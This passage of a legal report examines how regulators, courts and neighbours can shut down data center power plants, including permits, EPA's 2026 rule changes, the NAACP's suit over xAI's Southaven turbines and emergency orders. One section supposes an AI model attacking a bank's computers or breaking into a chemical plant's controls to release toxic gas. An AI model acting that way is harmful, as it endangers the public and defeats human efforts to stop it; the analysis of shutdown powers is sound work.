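Limits already in a permit can stop a machine much faster than revoking the permit can. If a catalyst fails and the turbine can no longer meet its emission limit, the owner must fix the problem or stop the turbine. Under Title V permits, an owner cannot defend a violation by arguing that compliance would have required halting operations. In Utah, the developer Novva has a state permit that limits its diesel generators to 42 hours a year, Grist reported. In March 2025, Novva asked for a two-year presidential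 exemption so that it could run 96 diesels without limits while it finished a gas plant. Its chief executive said the government never replied. The president's exemption power covers only federal standards for hazardous pollutants, so it probably could not have lifted the state limits.

In England, the Environment Agency can serve a suspension notice under the Environmental Permitting (England and Wales) Regulations 2016 if running a plant risks serious pollution, even if the operator has not broken its permit. The permit then stops authorizing the activities named in the notice, and an appeal does not put the notice on hold. Revoking a permit is slower, because it takes at least 20 working days' notice and an appeal normally delays it. In the European Union, if a permit breach poses an immediate danger to health or threatens immediate, significant harm to the environment, Article 8 of the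 Industrial Emissions Directive requires the plant to suspend operation until it complies again. Both laws concern pollution, so neither would let a regulator act because an AI model is dangerous.

### Running without a valid permit

A plant that needs a permit and has none is in a much weaker position than a permitted plant, because the government does not have to revoke anything. If a company violates a state plan or a permit issued under that plan, section 113 of the Clean Air Act requires EPA to notify the company and the state and then wait 30 days. EPA can then order the company to comply, impose a limited penalty itself, or have the Justice Department sue.

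EPA must usually offer the company a meeting before an order takes effect, and the order can give the company up to a year to comply. If the company ignores the order, the government has to ask a federal court for an injunction. The judge can order the company to shut off the turbines and punish it for contempt if it disobeys, but can also let the turbines run while the company applies for a permit and installs controls. EPA's past New Source Review settlements with coal plants mostly required new controls and penalties instead of immediate closure.

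A court can impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation that lasted all year would cost at most about $45 million. By Cleanview's figures, about four megawatts of AI computing earn that much in a year, so for a campus of several hundred megawatts, the penalty is a tolerable cost of starting early. Executives may worry more about criminal prosecution, since a knowing violation can carry up to five years in prison.

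Delay can weaken the government's case. The government generally has five years to seek penalties, and several federal appeals courts have treated building without a New Source Review permit as a single violation that ends when construction does. Most data center gas plants are too new for this deadline to matter yet.

The main obstacle in 2026 is that the officials who control federal enforcement are trying to speed up data center construction. Private groups can bring a citizen suit after 60 days' notice, but EPA can block one by diligently pursuing its own case in court, as WilmerHale's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* points out. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* reports that the Justice Department has also asked a judge to dismiss the NAACP's suit against xAI, citing national security.

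### San Antonio: four permits for two campuses

Opponents may also argue that a plant with permits lacks the one it needs. Vantage, the developer of the islanded campus in Sterling, is building two data center campuses on the west side of San Antonio, and its partner VoltaGrid is building 423 megawatts of gas-fired generation for them. Each company got its own minor-source permit at each campus, Vantage for diesel generators and VoltaGrid for gas engines. On July 22, 2026, Sierra Club and Public Citizen (2026) gave notice that they would sue, arguing that each campus is a single major source.

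At the Omicron Drive campus, VoltaGrid's permit covers 80 gas engines and caps their nitrogen oxides at 49.97 tons a year, just under the 50-ton threshold. The groups calculate that the engines could emit 1,429.63 tons if they ran all year without controls. At that rate, about 18 tons per engine, three engines would cross the threshold. To stay within the cap, the engines would need controls that removed more than 96% of the pollution, or could run only about 300 hours a year. The groups say the permit requires no controls or operating limits, and too little monitoring to enforce the cap. In June VoltaGrid applied to add operating limits, which the groups consider too weak.

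Their argument about splitting does not depend on that calculation. Regulators treat equipment as one source if it is on adjacent land, belongs to the same industrial group and is under common control. Vantage's permit for 86 diesels at Omicron Drive allows another 99.8 tons. The companies' own limits total 149.77 tons, three times the threshold. The companies' best answer is probably that they are separate businesses, so neither controls the other's equipment. The groups reply that the power plants exist only to serve the data centers and that the companies run the project as partners.

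VoltaGrid's most awkward problem may be an apparent arithmetic error. Its Omicron Drive permit allows 31.54 tons of formaldehyde but only 24.29 tons of volatile organic compounds, a category that includes formaldehyde. The groups say VoltaGrid left the formaldehyde out of the total. Adding it gives 55.83 tons, above the 50-ton threshold for these compounds even if the plant counts as a separate source and meets every limit in its permit.

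The notice also accuses Vantage of using diesel generators as the main power source at its other campus, on Rogers Road, before the gas plant there was ready. The permit allows them only as backup. A court could order Vantage to stop using the generators this way without deciding whether the campus is one source or two.

Vantage said it takes its environmental responsibilities seriously, according to Texas Public Radio's *Environmental groups threaten lawsuit over West Side San Antonio data centers* (2026). The groups sued in federal court on September 21, as reported in Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Groups Sue Illegal Data Center Power Plant Projects in San Antonio* (2026). If they win, both campuses would need major-source permits, which involve stricter controls and public hearings. The judge would then have to decide whether the engines could run in the meantime.

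### EPA's changes in 2026

EPA has made permits easier to get or avoid this year. In January, its *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) set new emission standards and created a category for temporary turbines that burn up to 850 million Btu of fuel an hour, enough to generate roughly 85 megawatts at the efficiency in the example above. These turbines can stay at one location for up to 24 months under an emission limit of 25 parts per million, and a manufacturer's certificate largely replaces the usual testing.

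EPA also tried to stop companies from using the temporary category indefinitely. An owner cannot restart the 24-month period by replacing one temporary turbine with another or by moving a turbine around the site. If a turbine stays longer than 24 months, it loses its temporary status retroactively from the first day, and the owner becomes liable for any standards the turbine failed to meet during those two years.

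The January rule still treats a turbine on a trailer as a stationary source and does not exempt portable turbines from permits. It excludes turbines that qualify as "nonroad engines," the legal category for equipment such as construction machinery, but the exclusion has no effect until EPA adopts emission standards for such turbines. In March, EPA's air chief confirmed that the agency was considering classifying data center generators as mobile sources (Collins and Boudreau, 2026, *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet*). By September a proposal was under way, according to an environmental lawyer quoted in *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (Harder, 2026).

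This change would weaken shutdown powers more than anything EPA has done. Turbines that counted as mobile would no longer need stationary-source permits, so agencies would have no permits to refuse or revoke, and running without one would not be a violation. EPA would mainly regulate the manufacturers, who would have to certify their turbines. States could still regulate some aspects of how owners use nonroad engines, such as hours of operation.

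EPA also proposed in May to let developers do more construction before they have a permit. If it adopts the rule, agencies will more often decide whether to refuse a permit after the developer has spent a lot of money on the site.

In a July 16 memorandum, EPA concluded that its Acid Rain Program does not apply to islanded power plants. The program caps sulfur dioxide from power plants and requires them to monitor their emissions continuously. EPA (2026) explained that the program covers facilities that sell electricity or must report to the Energy Department as generating units, and that islanded plants do neither. A plant that later connects to the grid may come under the program.

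Earthjustice's *Acid Rain Program and “Islanded” Power Generation Facilities* (2026), a letter asking EPA to withdraw the memorandum, disputes this reading. EPA's regulations define a utility as anyone who sells electricity, and the memorandum's example is a 500-megawatt plant serving a data center that another company owns. Presumably the plant would sell its power to that company. Earthjustice has the better argument for a plant like this, but a weaker one where the same company owns both the turbines and the computers.

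Gas contains little sulfur, so the cap matters less than the obligations that come with it. Power plants in the program need a Title V permit whatever their emissions. An islanded plant outside the program may need no operating permit if it is below the major-source thresholds, and the January rule also exempted non-major turbines from Title V. The memorandum leaves New Source Review, the turbine standards and the limits on hazardous pollutants in force, so a large islanded gas plant still needs its main permits. Because EPA issued the memorandum without a formal rulemaking, a later administration could reverse it fairly easily.

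### Power sources with little or no exhaust

The Act's permit programs for stationary sources apply only to equipment that emits or may emit a regulated pollutant, so they largely don't cover solar panels, batteries or nuclear reactors. They also largely don't cover some fuel cells, because these emit very little nitrogen oxide. Those fuel cells still release carbon dioxide, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that greenhouse gases alone cannot make a plant a major source. State rules on fuel cells vary, and a large installation may need a minor-source permit.

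For now these exceptions cover a small part of the industry, since turbines and engines make up most of the planned capacity. A campus that ran on solar power and batteries would probably still keep diesel generators for outages, and its owner would need air permits for them. But an order to shut those generators down would leave the computers running until the main supply failed.

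## The lawsuit to switch off xAI's turbines in Mississippi

When the agencies that issue air permits decline to act against a power plant, its neighbors can ask a court to shut it down. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, is trying this in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI has been running dozens of gas turbines without air permits to power its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis. The case is the closest anyone has come so far to testing whether a court will order such a shutdown. Because the federal government and the state both defend the plant, it also tests whether a private group can win a shutdown that the executive branch opposes. SpaceX now owns xAI and calls it SpaceXAI, but the court papers use the old name.

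### The Memphis precedent

xAI opened its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, in 2024, before the local utility could supply enough power. It filled the gap with gas turbines on trailers, and it had no air permits for them. The Shelby County health department took the view that a turbine needed no permit if it stayed in one place for less than a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit that represents the NAACP, counted 35 turbines from the air in the spring of 2025.

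In June 2025 the NAACP gave notice that it would sue. The county issued a permit for 15 turbines in early July. The permit requires catalysts to remove nitrogen oxides, according to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The threatened lawsuit apparently went no further, so no judge decided whether the earlier turbines had been legal. By then those turbines had supplied xAI with power for about a year.

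### Southaven

xAI took the same approach in Southaven that month. On July 25, 2025, it told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that it planned to start with temporary turbines. The department replied four days later, in a two-paragraph letter, that they needed no permits. It reasoned that each turbine was "mobile" because it would stay on a trailer, and "temporary" because it would be on the site for less than 12 months.

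The site had 18 turbines by the end of August and 27, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, by December. xAI kept adding turbines after the dispute reached court. Aerial photographs showed 33 in April 2026 and court filings showed 57 in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). By October the suit concerned 69, according to Lin's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). xAI said that month that it had removed nearly a dozen, so the 69 may include some that are gone.

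xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech had meanwhile applied for a major-source permit for a separate set of permanent turbines. The state took about six and a half months to issue it, in March 2026, and it covers 41 turbines. The permit requires pollution controls, which the NAACP considers inadequate, and the group has appealed. It does not cover the temporary turbines. Because the permanent ones are late, the state has let xAI keep some of the temporary ones for five months beyond the original 12.

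### How a citizen suit works

The Clean Air Act lets private parties sue a company that violates an emission limit or builds a major source of air pollution without a permit. The plaintiff must have standing, which means an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. An organization can rely on injuries to its members. The NAACP submitted statements from six members, two of whom live less than a mile from the turbines.

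The 60-day notice gives the company time to comply and the government time to bring its own case. It is required only for some claims, including violations of emission limits. A group could sue immediately if its only claim was that a company was building a major source without a permit. The NAACP sent its notice on February 13, 2026, and sued 60 days later, on April 14.

A court can impose penalties and order the company to comply, but the plaintiff gets no damages. The penalties go to the US Treasury, though a judge can direct up to $100,000 of them to projects that benefit public health or the environment. A final judgment in a case like this can take years, so on May 6 the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines until xAI had permits and pollution controls for them.

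### The four-part test

To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must show that:

1. it is likely to win the case;
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
3. the balance of hardships is in its favor;
4. the injunction would serve the public interest.

The NAACP is strongest on the first point. xAI does not claim to have permits for the temporary turbines, and the NAACP's expert calculated that 33 of them could emit about 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, ten times the major-source threshold. The main dispute is therefore whether the turbines are exempt.

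Mississippi's air plan exempts mobile sources but does not define them. The NAACP looked to EPA's regulations, which limit the term to motor vehicles, nonroad vehicles and nonroad engines. An engine subject to EPA's emission standards for stationary sources cannot be a nonroad engine, and these turbines are subject to such standards. Even the smaller models are almost 100 feet long and weigh more than 200,000 pounds. The turbines stand on concrete pads and have their own gas, water and electric lines. The state plan also provides a type of permit for plants that stay at a site only briefly, which would make little sense if temporary plants were exempt.

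xAI relied on the state's letter. That is useful evidence of good faith, but courts have allowed citizen suits to continue after a state agency decided that no permit was necessary. Judge Debra Brown, who is hearing the case, has since rejected the argument that the turbines are mobile sources.

Irreparable harm is harder to prove. In *Amoco Production Co. v. Village of Gambell* (1987), the Supreme Court held that judges may not presume it just because a company has broken an environmental law. The NAACP's members describe spending less time outdoors and worrying about existing heart and lung conditions. One of them, a nurse, moved away. The group also cites MZX Tech's own modeling, which predicted pollution from the permanent plant above regulators' screening levels as far as 20 kilometers away. That plant would emit about 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and the temporary turbines could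 emit several times as much.

xAI answers that the area officially meets federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. It also says that monitoring and modeling show the turbines have not caused any violations. It could be right about this and the neighbors could still be suffering harm, because fine particles are dangerous even at levels below the standard. The question for the judge is how much the turbines have added to the pollution these people breathe. One of the NAACP's comparisons does not help with that. It sets the 1,733 tons that 27 turbines could emit in a year of continuous running against the 743 tons that the area's next largest industrial source actually emitted.

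On the balance of hardships, xAI told a federal appeals court that an injunction would make Grok, its AI model, "effectively cease to function" and cost the company billions of dollars. It said the Southaven facilities also support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The NAACP replies that permits and pollution controls are ordinary costs of business, and that xAI chose to build before it had them. Judges often give less weight to a hardship that a company brought on itself, but they would be reluctant to ignore one this large.

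If xAI is right about the consequences, an injunction would stop the computers, which many shutdown orders against generators would not do. The judge could instead issue a narrower injunction that stops only the turbines without adequate controls for smog-forming pollution, or that gives xAI a deadline to install catalysts. According to the NAACP's expert, the 14 smallest of the 33 turbines on the site in April had adequate controls.

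A federal court can also require a plaintiff to post a bond to compensate the defendant if the injunction turns out to be a mistake. A bond close to xAI's claimed losses would end the NAACP's request. The group has asked the judge to waive the bond or set a nominal one, as courts often do in environmental cases.

Courts consider national security as part of the public interest, and the precedents favor the military. The four-part test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on the Navy's sonar training that lower courts had imposed to protect whales. *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982) is closer to the facts in Southaven. The Navy was dropping ordnance into the sea off Puerto Rico without the water pollution permit it needed, and the Court held that a judge could let it continue while it applied for one. The NAACP argues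 that Congress settled how to weigh these interests when it passed the Clean Air Act, but that argument is hard to reconcile with the 1982 decision.

Both cases were about the Navy's own exercises. xAI is a private supplier with hundreds of millions of other users, so a judge could reasonably ask how much of the data center the military needs.

### The government steps in

In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) asked on June 15 to join the case as a plaintiff and end it, even though it supported the defendant, xAI. A plaintiff can normally drop a case without the judge's approval until the defendant files an answer or a motion for summary judgment, and xAI had filed neither. The department said it could use this rule to drop the NAACP's claims, and that the court had no authority to review its reasons.

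The department based part of its argument on the Clean Air Act, in which Congress made EPA and the states the main enforcers and gave the federal government a right to intervene in citizen suits at any time. The department reasoned that if the government can block a citizen suit by pursuing its own case, it must also be able to block one when it wants no enforcement at all. It also argued from Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the president. On this view, a private group that seeks fines for the Treasury over the president's objection is using a power that belongs to the executive.

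The first argument's weakness is that the Clean Air Act does not mention a government right to dismiss citizen suits. Congress could have included one, as it did in the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the government but explicitly lets the government end their cases. Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* describes the Justice Department as seeking an implied version of that power. Legal experts interviewed for E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights* said the approach was the opposite of how citizen suits are supposed to work.

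The Justice Department also seems to have made a procedural mistake. The NAACP argued that only EPA could intervene, and the original motion did not include the agency. *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that in July the department said EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, also supported the motion.

### The national-security defense

In his evidence, Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security." He said Grok had helped US forces fire over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours in the war with Iran, through the military's Maven targeting system. He also said Grok was one of three advanced AI models suitable for critical missions on secret and top-secret networks, and that its government version had features no other model offered.

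This shows that the military uses Grok, but it is weaker evidence that the military needs the Southaven turbines. In the passages the Justice Department quoted, Stanley warned of the consequences if limits on energy or reserve computing kept the military from deploying, refining and upgrading Grok. He did not say there that the military's version runs at Colossus 2, or that it could not run elsewhere. xAI went further in its October brief to the appeals court, stating that the military relied on Grok for targeting in "an ongoing military conflict." A judge deciding the injunction would probably want to know how much computing the military's use of Grok requires and whether other sites could supply it.

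Mississippi Governor Tate Reeves wrote in a May 29 letter that a shutdown would immediately and substantially disrupt the state's economy. He cited about $20 billion of xAI investment in the state, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit* reported that he also repeated the state's position that the turbines were mobile sources.

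In its motion, the Justice Department did not invoke any power to exempt the turbines from the Clean Air Act. If the department cannot end the case, the judge will weigh its national-security evidence along with other factors when deciding on the injunction.

### Two rulings in October

On October 19, Brown let the government join the case but refused to let it dismiss the NAACP's claims. She wrote that EPA's role as a primary enforcer did not give the government complete control over litigation under the Act. In her view, Congress meant to let individuals sue even when federal and state governments decline to enforce the law. Before the decision, Greenberg Traurig pointed out that a ruling for the NAACP would confirm that private groups can sometimes sue even after a state agency has approved what the company is doing.

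Four days later the government filed a claim against the NAACP, asking Brown to declare that the suit cannot proceed over the government's objection. Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) explains that the court had told EPA to file a formal pleading. The claim largely repeats the arguments Brown had just rejected, but it could give the government another route to an appeal.

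On October 30 Brown denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan, that the NAACP could sue under the Act, and that citizen suits were constitutional. She rejected the Article II argument, saying that plaintiffs who sue in their own name over harm to themselves "are not exercising the federal government's executive power" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026).

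Neither ruling establishes that xAI broke the law. On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. The NAACP still has to prove its emissions figures and that the Act required permits for these turbines. But whether the turbines count as mobile depends mostly on how the state plan is interpreted, and Brown is unlikely to change her mind about that. xAI has lost what looked like its best defense, at least in her court. EPA's proposal to treat some data center generators as mobile sources might help other companies later, but it would not automatically change Mississippi's plan or excuse past violations.

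### The Fifth Circuit

The government had gone to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas, before Brown issued either ruling. She had said she intended to deny intervention but had not issued a written order. The government treated the delay as a denial, appealed, and asked the Fifth Circuit to pause the case. xAI supported the request in a brief on October 12. A week later Brown allowed the intervention, which presumably removed most of the reason for the appeal. She decided xAI's motion on October 30, so the case was evidently not on hold by then.

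The government can still try to bring the question of dismissal before the Fifth Circuit, which may be more sympathetic. In a 2024 citizen suit against ExxonMobil, eight of that court's judges warned that citizen suits could usurp the executive's role in enforcing the law. Seven judges rejected that concern, partly because the federal government supported the suit. The government opposes the NAACP's suit in Southaven, so the NAACP can rely less on their reasoning.

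A party can usually appeal only after a final judgment, but it can immediately appeal a decision to grant or refuse a preliminary injunction. If Brown ordered the turbines off, xAI could immediately ask the Fifth Circuit to suspend the order, and the government, now a party, could support the request. The appeals court can act within days, so the turbines might never stop for long.

The case could eventually reach the Supreme Court. The Court's decision in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) lets citizens seek penalties paid to the Treasury, because the penalties deter further violations that would harm those citizens. The Justice Department has said it may ask the Court to overturn that decision. Overturning it would threaten the penalties more than the injunction, since stopping the pollution is a direct remedy for the people breathing it.

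### How long it has taken

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since notice |
|---|---|---|
| February 13 | NAACP gives notice | 0 |
| April 14 | NAACP sues | 60 |
| May 6 | NAACP requests a preliminary injunction | 82 |
| June 15 | xAI and the government seek dismissal | 122 |
| August 24 | Original date for the injunction hearing | 192 |
| October 19 | Brown refuses to let the government end the suit | 248 |
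| October 30 | Brown denies xAI's motion to dismiss | 259 |

News coverage through early November mentions no decision on the injunction, so the request was probably still pending almost six months after the NAACP made it. The August hearing seems to have been delayed, because xAI described an injunction hearing as still to come in its October 12 brief. By contrast, xAI installed its first 18 turbines in about a month, and after the NAACP gave notice, it more than doubled the 27 turbines it had at the time.

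Some of the delay comes from ordinary procedure. The 60-day notice and the exchange of briefs would have taken until June even if the government had not objected. The government's attempt to end the case failed, but it added another four months, and the turbines could keep running in the meantime.

Federal courts can move much faster than this. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing from the other side, although an order granted without hearing from them generally lasts no more than 14 days unless the judge extends it. The plaintiff has to show an immediate danger. An explosion risk or a toxic leak might qualify, but a gradual increase in the risk of heart and lung disease qualifies less clearly. The NAACP does not appear to have asked for a temporary restraining order.

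Delay also reduces what an injunction could achieve. The NAACP wants to stop turbines that have no permits, and xAI is replacing them with permitted turbines. xAI says a state order gives each temporary turbine a retirement date. For the oldest ones, the five-month extension would run out around January 2027. If the permanent plant is working by then, an injunction could stop very little computing even if Brown ruled for the NAACP on every point. xAI would still face penalties for the months the turbines ran, because under Mississippi's rules a later permit does not excuse building without one.

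## Emergency orders to protect health and safety

The NAACP's lawsuit in Southaven has gone on for months while the turbines keep running. Some laws let officials shut down a plant before hearing the owner's objections if waiting would endanger people. The main federal example is section 303 of the Clean Air Act. States, counties and cities have comparable powers, and these powers all apply whether or not the plant is connected to the grid.

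### Section 303 of the Clean Air Act

Section 303, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, lets EPA act when it has evidence that a pollution source presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health or welfare, or to the environment. Normally the government would ask a federal court to stop the pollution immediately. If a lawsuit could not protect people quickly enough, EPA can issue its own order, which takes effect at once.

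Before suing or issuing an order, EPA must consult state and local authorities and try to confirm its evidence. An order lasts up to 60 days. If the government sues within that time, the order lasts another 14 days, or longer if the court agrees.

Congress has strengthened EPA's power under section 303 twice. Adashek explains in *Legislative History and a Recounting of § 303 Uses* that the 1970 version only let EPA go to court, and only if state and local authorities had failed to act. Congress added administrative orders in 1977 but limited them to 24 hours. In 1990 it extended them to 60 days and stopped requiring that state and local authorities had failed to act. Mississippi supports xAI's plant in Southaven, but its objection could not legally prevent EPA from using section 303 there.

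EPA interpreted the test broadly in its 1999 guidance, *Section 303 of the Clean Air Act*. The risk has to exist now, but the harm can be years away. A danger is substantial if there is reasonable cause for concern, and EPA does not have to estimate how many people will fall ill. A purely speculative risk is not enough. One example in the guidance is a power plant whose sulfur dioxide endangers people even though its emissions are within legal limits. Section 303 could therefore apply to a data center's turbines even if the owner had complied with valid permits. An order can close a whole facility, but the remedy should be proportionate to the danger.

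Neighbors cannot bring a section 303 case themselves, and EPA rarely does. Adashek lists 16 uses between 1971 and 2023, most of them involving chemicals, oil or asbestos and none against a power plant.

### Birmingham, 1971

In mid-November 1971, a layer of warm air trapped factory smoke over Birmingham, Alabama. Two measurements on November 16 showed 722 and 771 micrograms of particles per cubic meter, when the daily health standard was 260. The county health department asked 23 companies to reduce their emissions by about 60%, but they offered much smaller cuts. The county had no legal power to force them, and Alabama had not finished appointing its new air pollution commission. This account comes from *Another Look at the Air Pollution Crisis in Birmingham* (1974) by Walpole, the Justice Department's lawyer on the case.

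EPA asked the Justice Department to act early in the evening of November 17. By about midnight the lawyers had prepared their papers, including statements from a doctor, a county official and a meteorologist. They took the papers to Judge Sam Pointer's home at around 1 a.m., and he signed a temporary restraining order without hearing from the companies. The lawyers then telephoned every company between 2:30 and 5 a.m.

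The order reached all the companies about half a day after EPA's request and less than two days after the first alarming readings. It required them to eliminate nearly all their emissions but let them wind down over several hours to avoid damaging their furnaces. Gas turbines at a data center could stop faster. By the morning of November 19, rain and a change in the weather had cleared the air, and Pointer dissolved the order at the government's request.

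The government did not have to prove how much each plant had contributed to the smog. This could matter in northern Virginia, where thousands of diesel generators might run at once during a grid emergency. If the air were stagnant, EPA could presumably seek an order against a group of data centers without measuring each one's share of the pollution.

### Limetree Bay, 2021

The Limetree Bay refinery on St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, restarted in February 2021 after about nine years without processing oil. On February 4 it sprayed an oily mist over nearby homes and contaminated at least 70 cisterns that residents use to collect rainwater. In April the gas feeding its flare contained hydrogen sulfide at up to 565 times the legal limit, and three schools closed because of the smell. On May 12 the top of the flare caught fire and oil fell on homes again.

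EPA ordered the refinery to stop on May 14, two days after the fire and 99 days after the first incident. In its *Clean Air Act Emergency Order* (2021), the agency found that a lawsuit would not protect residents promptly. The head of EPA's Caribbean division signed the order, which shows that the administrator does not have to issue such orders personally. EPA described the site's own power complex as part of the refinery's operations.

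The order took effect on receipt, but by then the refinery was already shutting down. According to the government's complaint in *United States of America v. Limetree Bay Refining, LLC* (2021), the company said on May 12 that it had stopped production and on May 13 that it had shut down all its process units. The order's main effect was to keep the refinery closed. The owner had to pay for independent audits and could not restart without EPA's approval while the order was in effect. Even so, the government believed that the flare kept emitting pollution until May 25 or 26.

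The Justice Department sued on July 12, the 59th day of the order, and filed an agreement with the company at the same time. EPA says the two filings extended the order. The case is good evidence that section 303 can prevent a restart, but weaker evidence that an order can quickly stop a plant whose owner wants to keep it running.

### Denka, 2023 to 2025

The Denka case involved slower harm. Denka Performance Elastomer made neoprene, a synthetic rubber, in LaPlace, Louisiana, and its plant emitted chloroprene, which EPA considers a likely carcinogen. AgencyIQ's *DOJ sues Denka, DuPont over Louisiana plant emissions* reported that air monitors had recorded an average chloroprene level of 1.46 micrograms per cubic meter over almost five years, about seven times EPA's threshold of 0.2 micrograms.

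The government sued on February 28, 2023, and requested a preliminary injunction three weeks later. Denka replied that someone who breathed its emissions all day for 70 years would face an added cancer risk of 5 in 10,000, which it did not consider an imminent danger. The case stalled for several months in 2024 after EPA issued a new emission rule, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Denka Performance Elastomer, LLC*. The judge had postponed the injunction hearing until trial, and the trial never took place.

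The Trump administration dropped the suit in March 2025. The Justice Department presented this as part of the president's campaign against diversity programs, but it also objected that the suit had not alleged a violation of any air quality standard. The case ended after 741 days without an order against the plant or a ruling on whether a long-term cancer risk can be imminent. Denka suspended operations in May 2025 for business reasons. EPA (2026) later called the legal theory behind the suit "expansive and improper."

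EPA's current leaders would therefore probably not use section 303 against a data center that complied with its permits. A later administration could return to the 1999 interpretation, but well-maintained gas turbines cause mostly gradual harm, which is more like the harm from Denka than the harm from Limetree. A failed catalyst, a gas leak or a smog episode would give EPA a stronger case.

### The danger has to come from pollution

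Section 303 of the Clean Air Act covers only danger from air pollution, and EPA can act only against people who cause or contribute to that pollution. The Act defines an air pollutant as a physical, chemical, biological or radioactive substance that enters the outdoor air. If an AI model were attacking a bank's computers, EPA could not use section 303 to shut down the turbines powering it, because the exhaust would not be the source of the danger.

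An AI system could conceivably cause pollution away from its data center, for instance by breaking into a chemical plant's controls and releasing a toxic gas. Under EPA's guidance, a person can contribute to pollution without owning the source or directly controlling the activity. EPA could argue that the AI system's operator contributed in this way and order the operator to stop the system. Nobody appears to have tried this, and a court might find the operator's connection to the pollution too remote.

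### State agencies and local inspectors

A state can act even if EPA does not. The Clean Air Act requires every state's air plan to provide emergency authority comparable to section 303. State agencies may also be able to suspend a license before holding a hearing, which is called summary suspension. Many states have adopted a version of this rule from a 1961 model law, which requires the agency to find that public health, safety or welfare "imperatively requires emergency action" and then promptly begin ordinary proceedings. The model law counts permits as licenses, so an agency could in principle suspend an air permit the same day.

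Texas is more restrictive, because an agency there needs a separate statute that specifically allows it to suspend a license summarily. An agency also can't use this power against an operator that has no permit. Data centers generally don't need a state license to run computers, so an agency would usually have to suspend a permit for the generators or other equipment.

Local fire and building officials can act sooner. Most enforce a version of the model codes published by the International Code Council, a nonprofit. The model fire code lets an official order everyone out of a building immediately if conditions inside, such as a battery fire or gas leak, present an imminent danger to the occupants. The model building code lets an official have utility service disconnected in an emergency to remove an immediate hazard to life or property. An islanded campus has no electric service to disconnect,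 but it usually has a gas line that an official could have disconnected in such an emergency.

Emergency orders can take effect within minutes, though an order to evacuate does not necessarily turn off the machines. The orders last only as long as the hazard, so once the owner has repaired a leak and passed an inspection, the official has no further reason to keep the site closed.

A certificate of occupancy gives an official more lasting control. A new building normally needs one before anyone can use it, so a city can delay a data center by refusing the certificate until the wiring, fire protection and generators meet the code. Under the model building code, the official can later suspend or revoke the certificate if the city issued it by mistake, the owner supplied incorrect information, or the building violates the code or a local ordinance. The owner can appeal, and can often keep the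 certificate by fixing the violation.

Local authority is weakest in some of the places where developers plan the largest off-grid campuses. Texas lets a county adopt a fire code only if that county or a neighboring one has more than 250,000 people, which excludes most of West Texas. The state fire marshal can still order owners there to correct dangerous conditions, but a site outside city limits may have no local inspector who can close it.

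### Nuisance suits

Noise and fumes can also be a legal nuisance. A private nuisance unreasonably interferes with neighbors' use of their land, and they can sue over it. A public nuisance unreasonably interferes with a right that everyone shares, such as public health or safety. A state attorney general, county or city can usually ask a court to stop a public nuisance. Private individuals can sue over one only if they have suffered a different kind of harm from the rest of the public.

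Southaven residents have brought a proposed class action in federal court over noise from xAI's power plant, which they say has reduced their home values and quality of life (Law360, *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*). xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to dismiss several of the claims (Law360, *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*). A noise claim does not depend on whether the turbines needed air permits, so residents could still object to the noise if EPA reclassified the turbines as mobile sources or xAI replaced them with permitted ones.

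Winning a nuisance case does not guarantee a shutdown, because courts often weigh the cost of closing a plant against the harm to its neighbors. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), New York's highest court agreed that a cement plant was a nuisance but let it stay open if it paid the neighbors permanent damages. The company had invested more than $45 million in the plant, and the damages came to $185,000. xAI's investment in Mississippi is reportedly about $20 billion. A judge could reasonably choose a smaller remedy, such as silencers, sound walls or limits on running at night.

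A valid air permit can also weaken a nuisance claim about pollution. In 2009 a federal judge ordered the Tennessee Valley Authority to install better controls at four coal plants because their emissions were a nuisance in North Carolina. An appeals court reversed the order the next year, partly because the states where the plants were located had permitted them to operate. This defense may be weaker against a noise claim, since air permits do not usually regulate sound.

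Courts can issue temporary restraining orders in nuisance cases too, but a dispute about constant noise is more likely to take months or years, and the plant can usually run in the meantime.

### Governors' disaster powers

A governor ordinarily cannot shut down a data center that already has its permits, but might be able to during a declared disaster. Under section 418.017 of the Texas Government Code, the governor may "commandeer or use any private property" if the governor finds this necessary to cope with a disaster, though the state may owe the owner compensation. The law's list of disasters includes explosions, air contamination and energy emergencies, which it defines as fuel shortages. A declaration lasts up to 30 days. The governor can renew it, and the legislature can end it.

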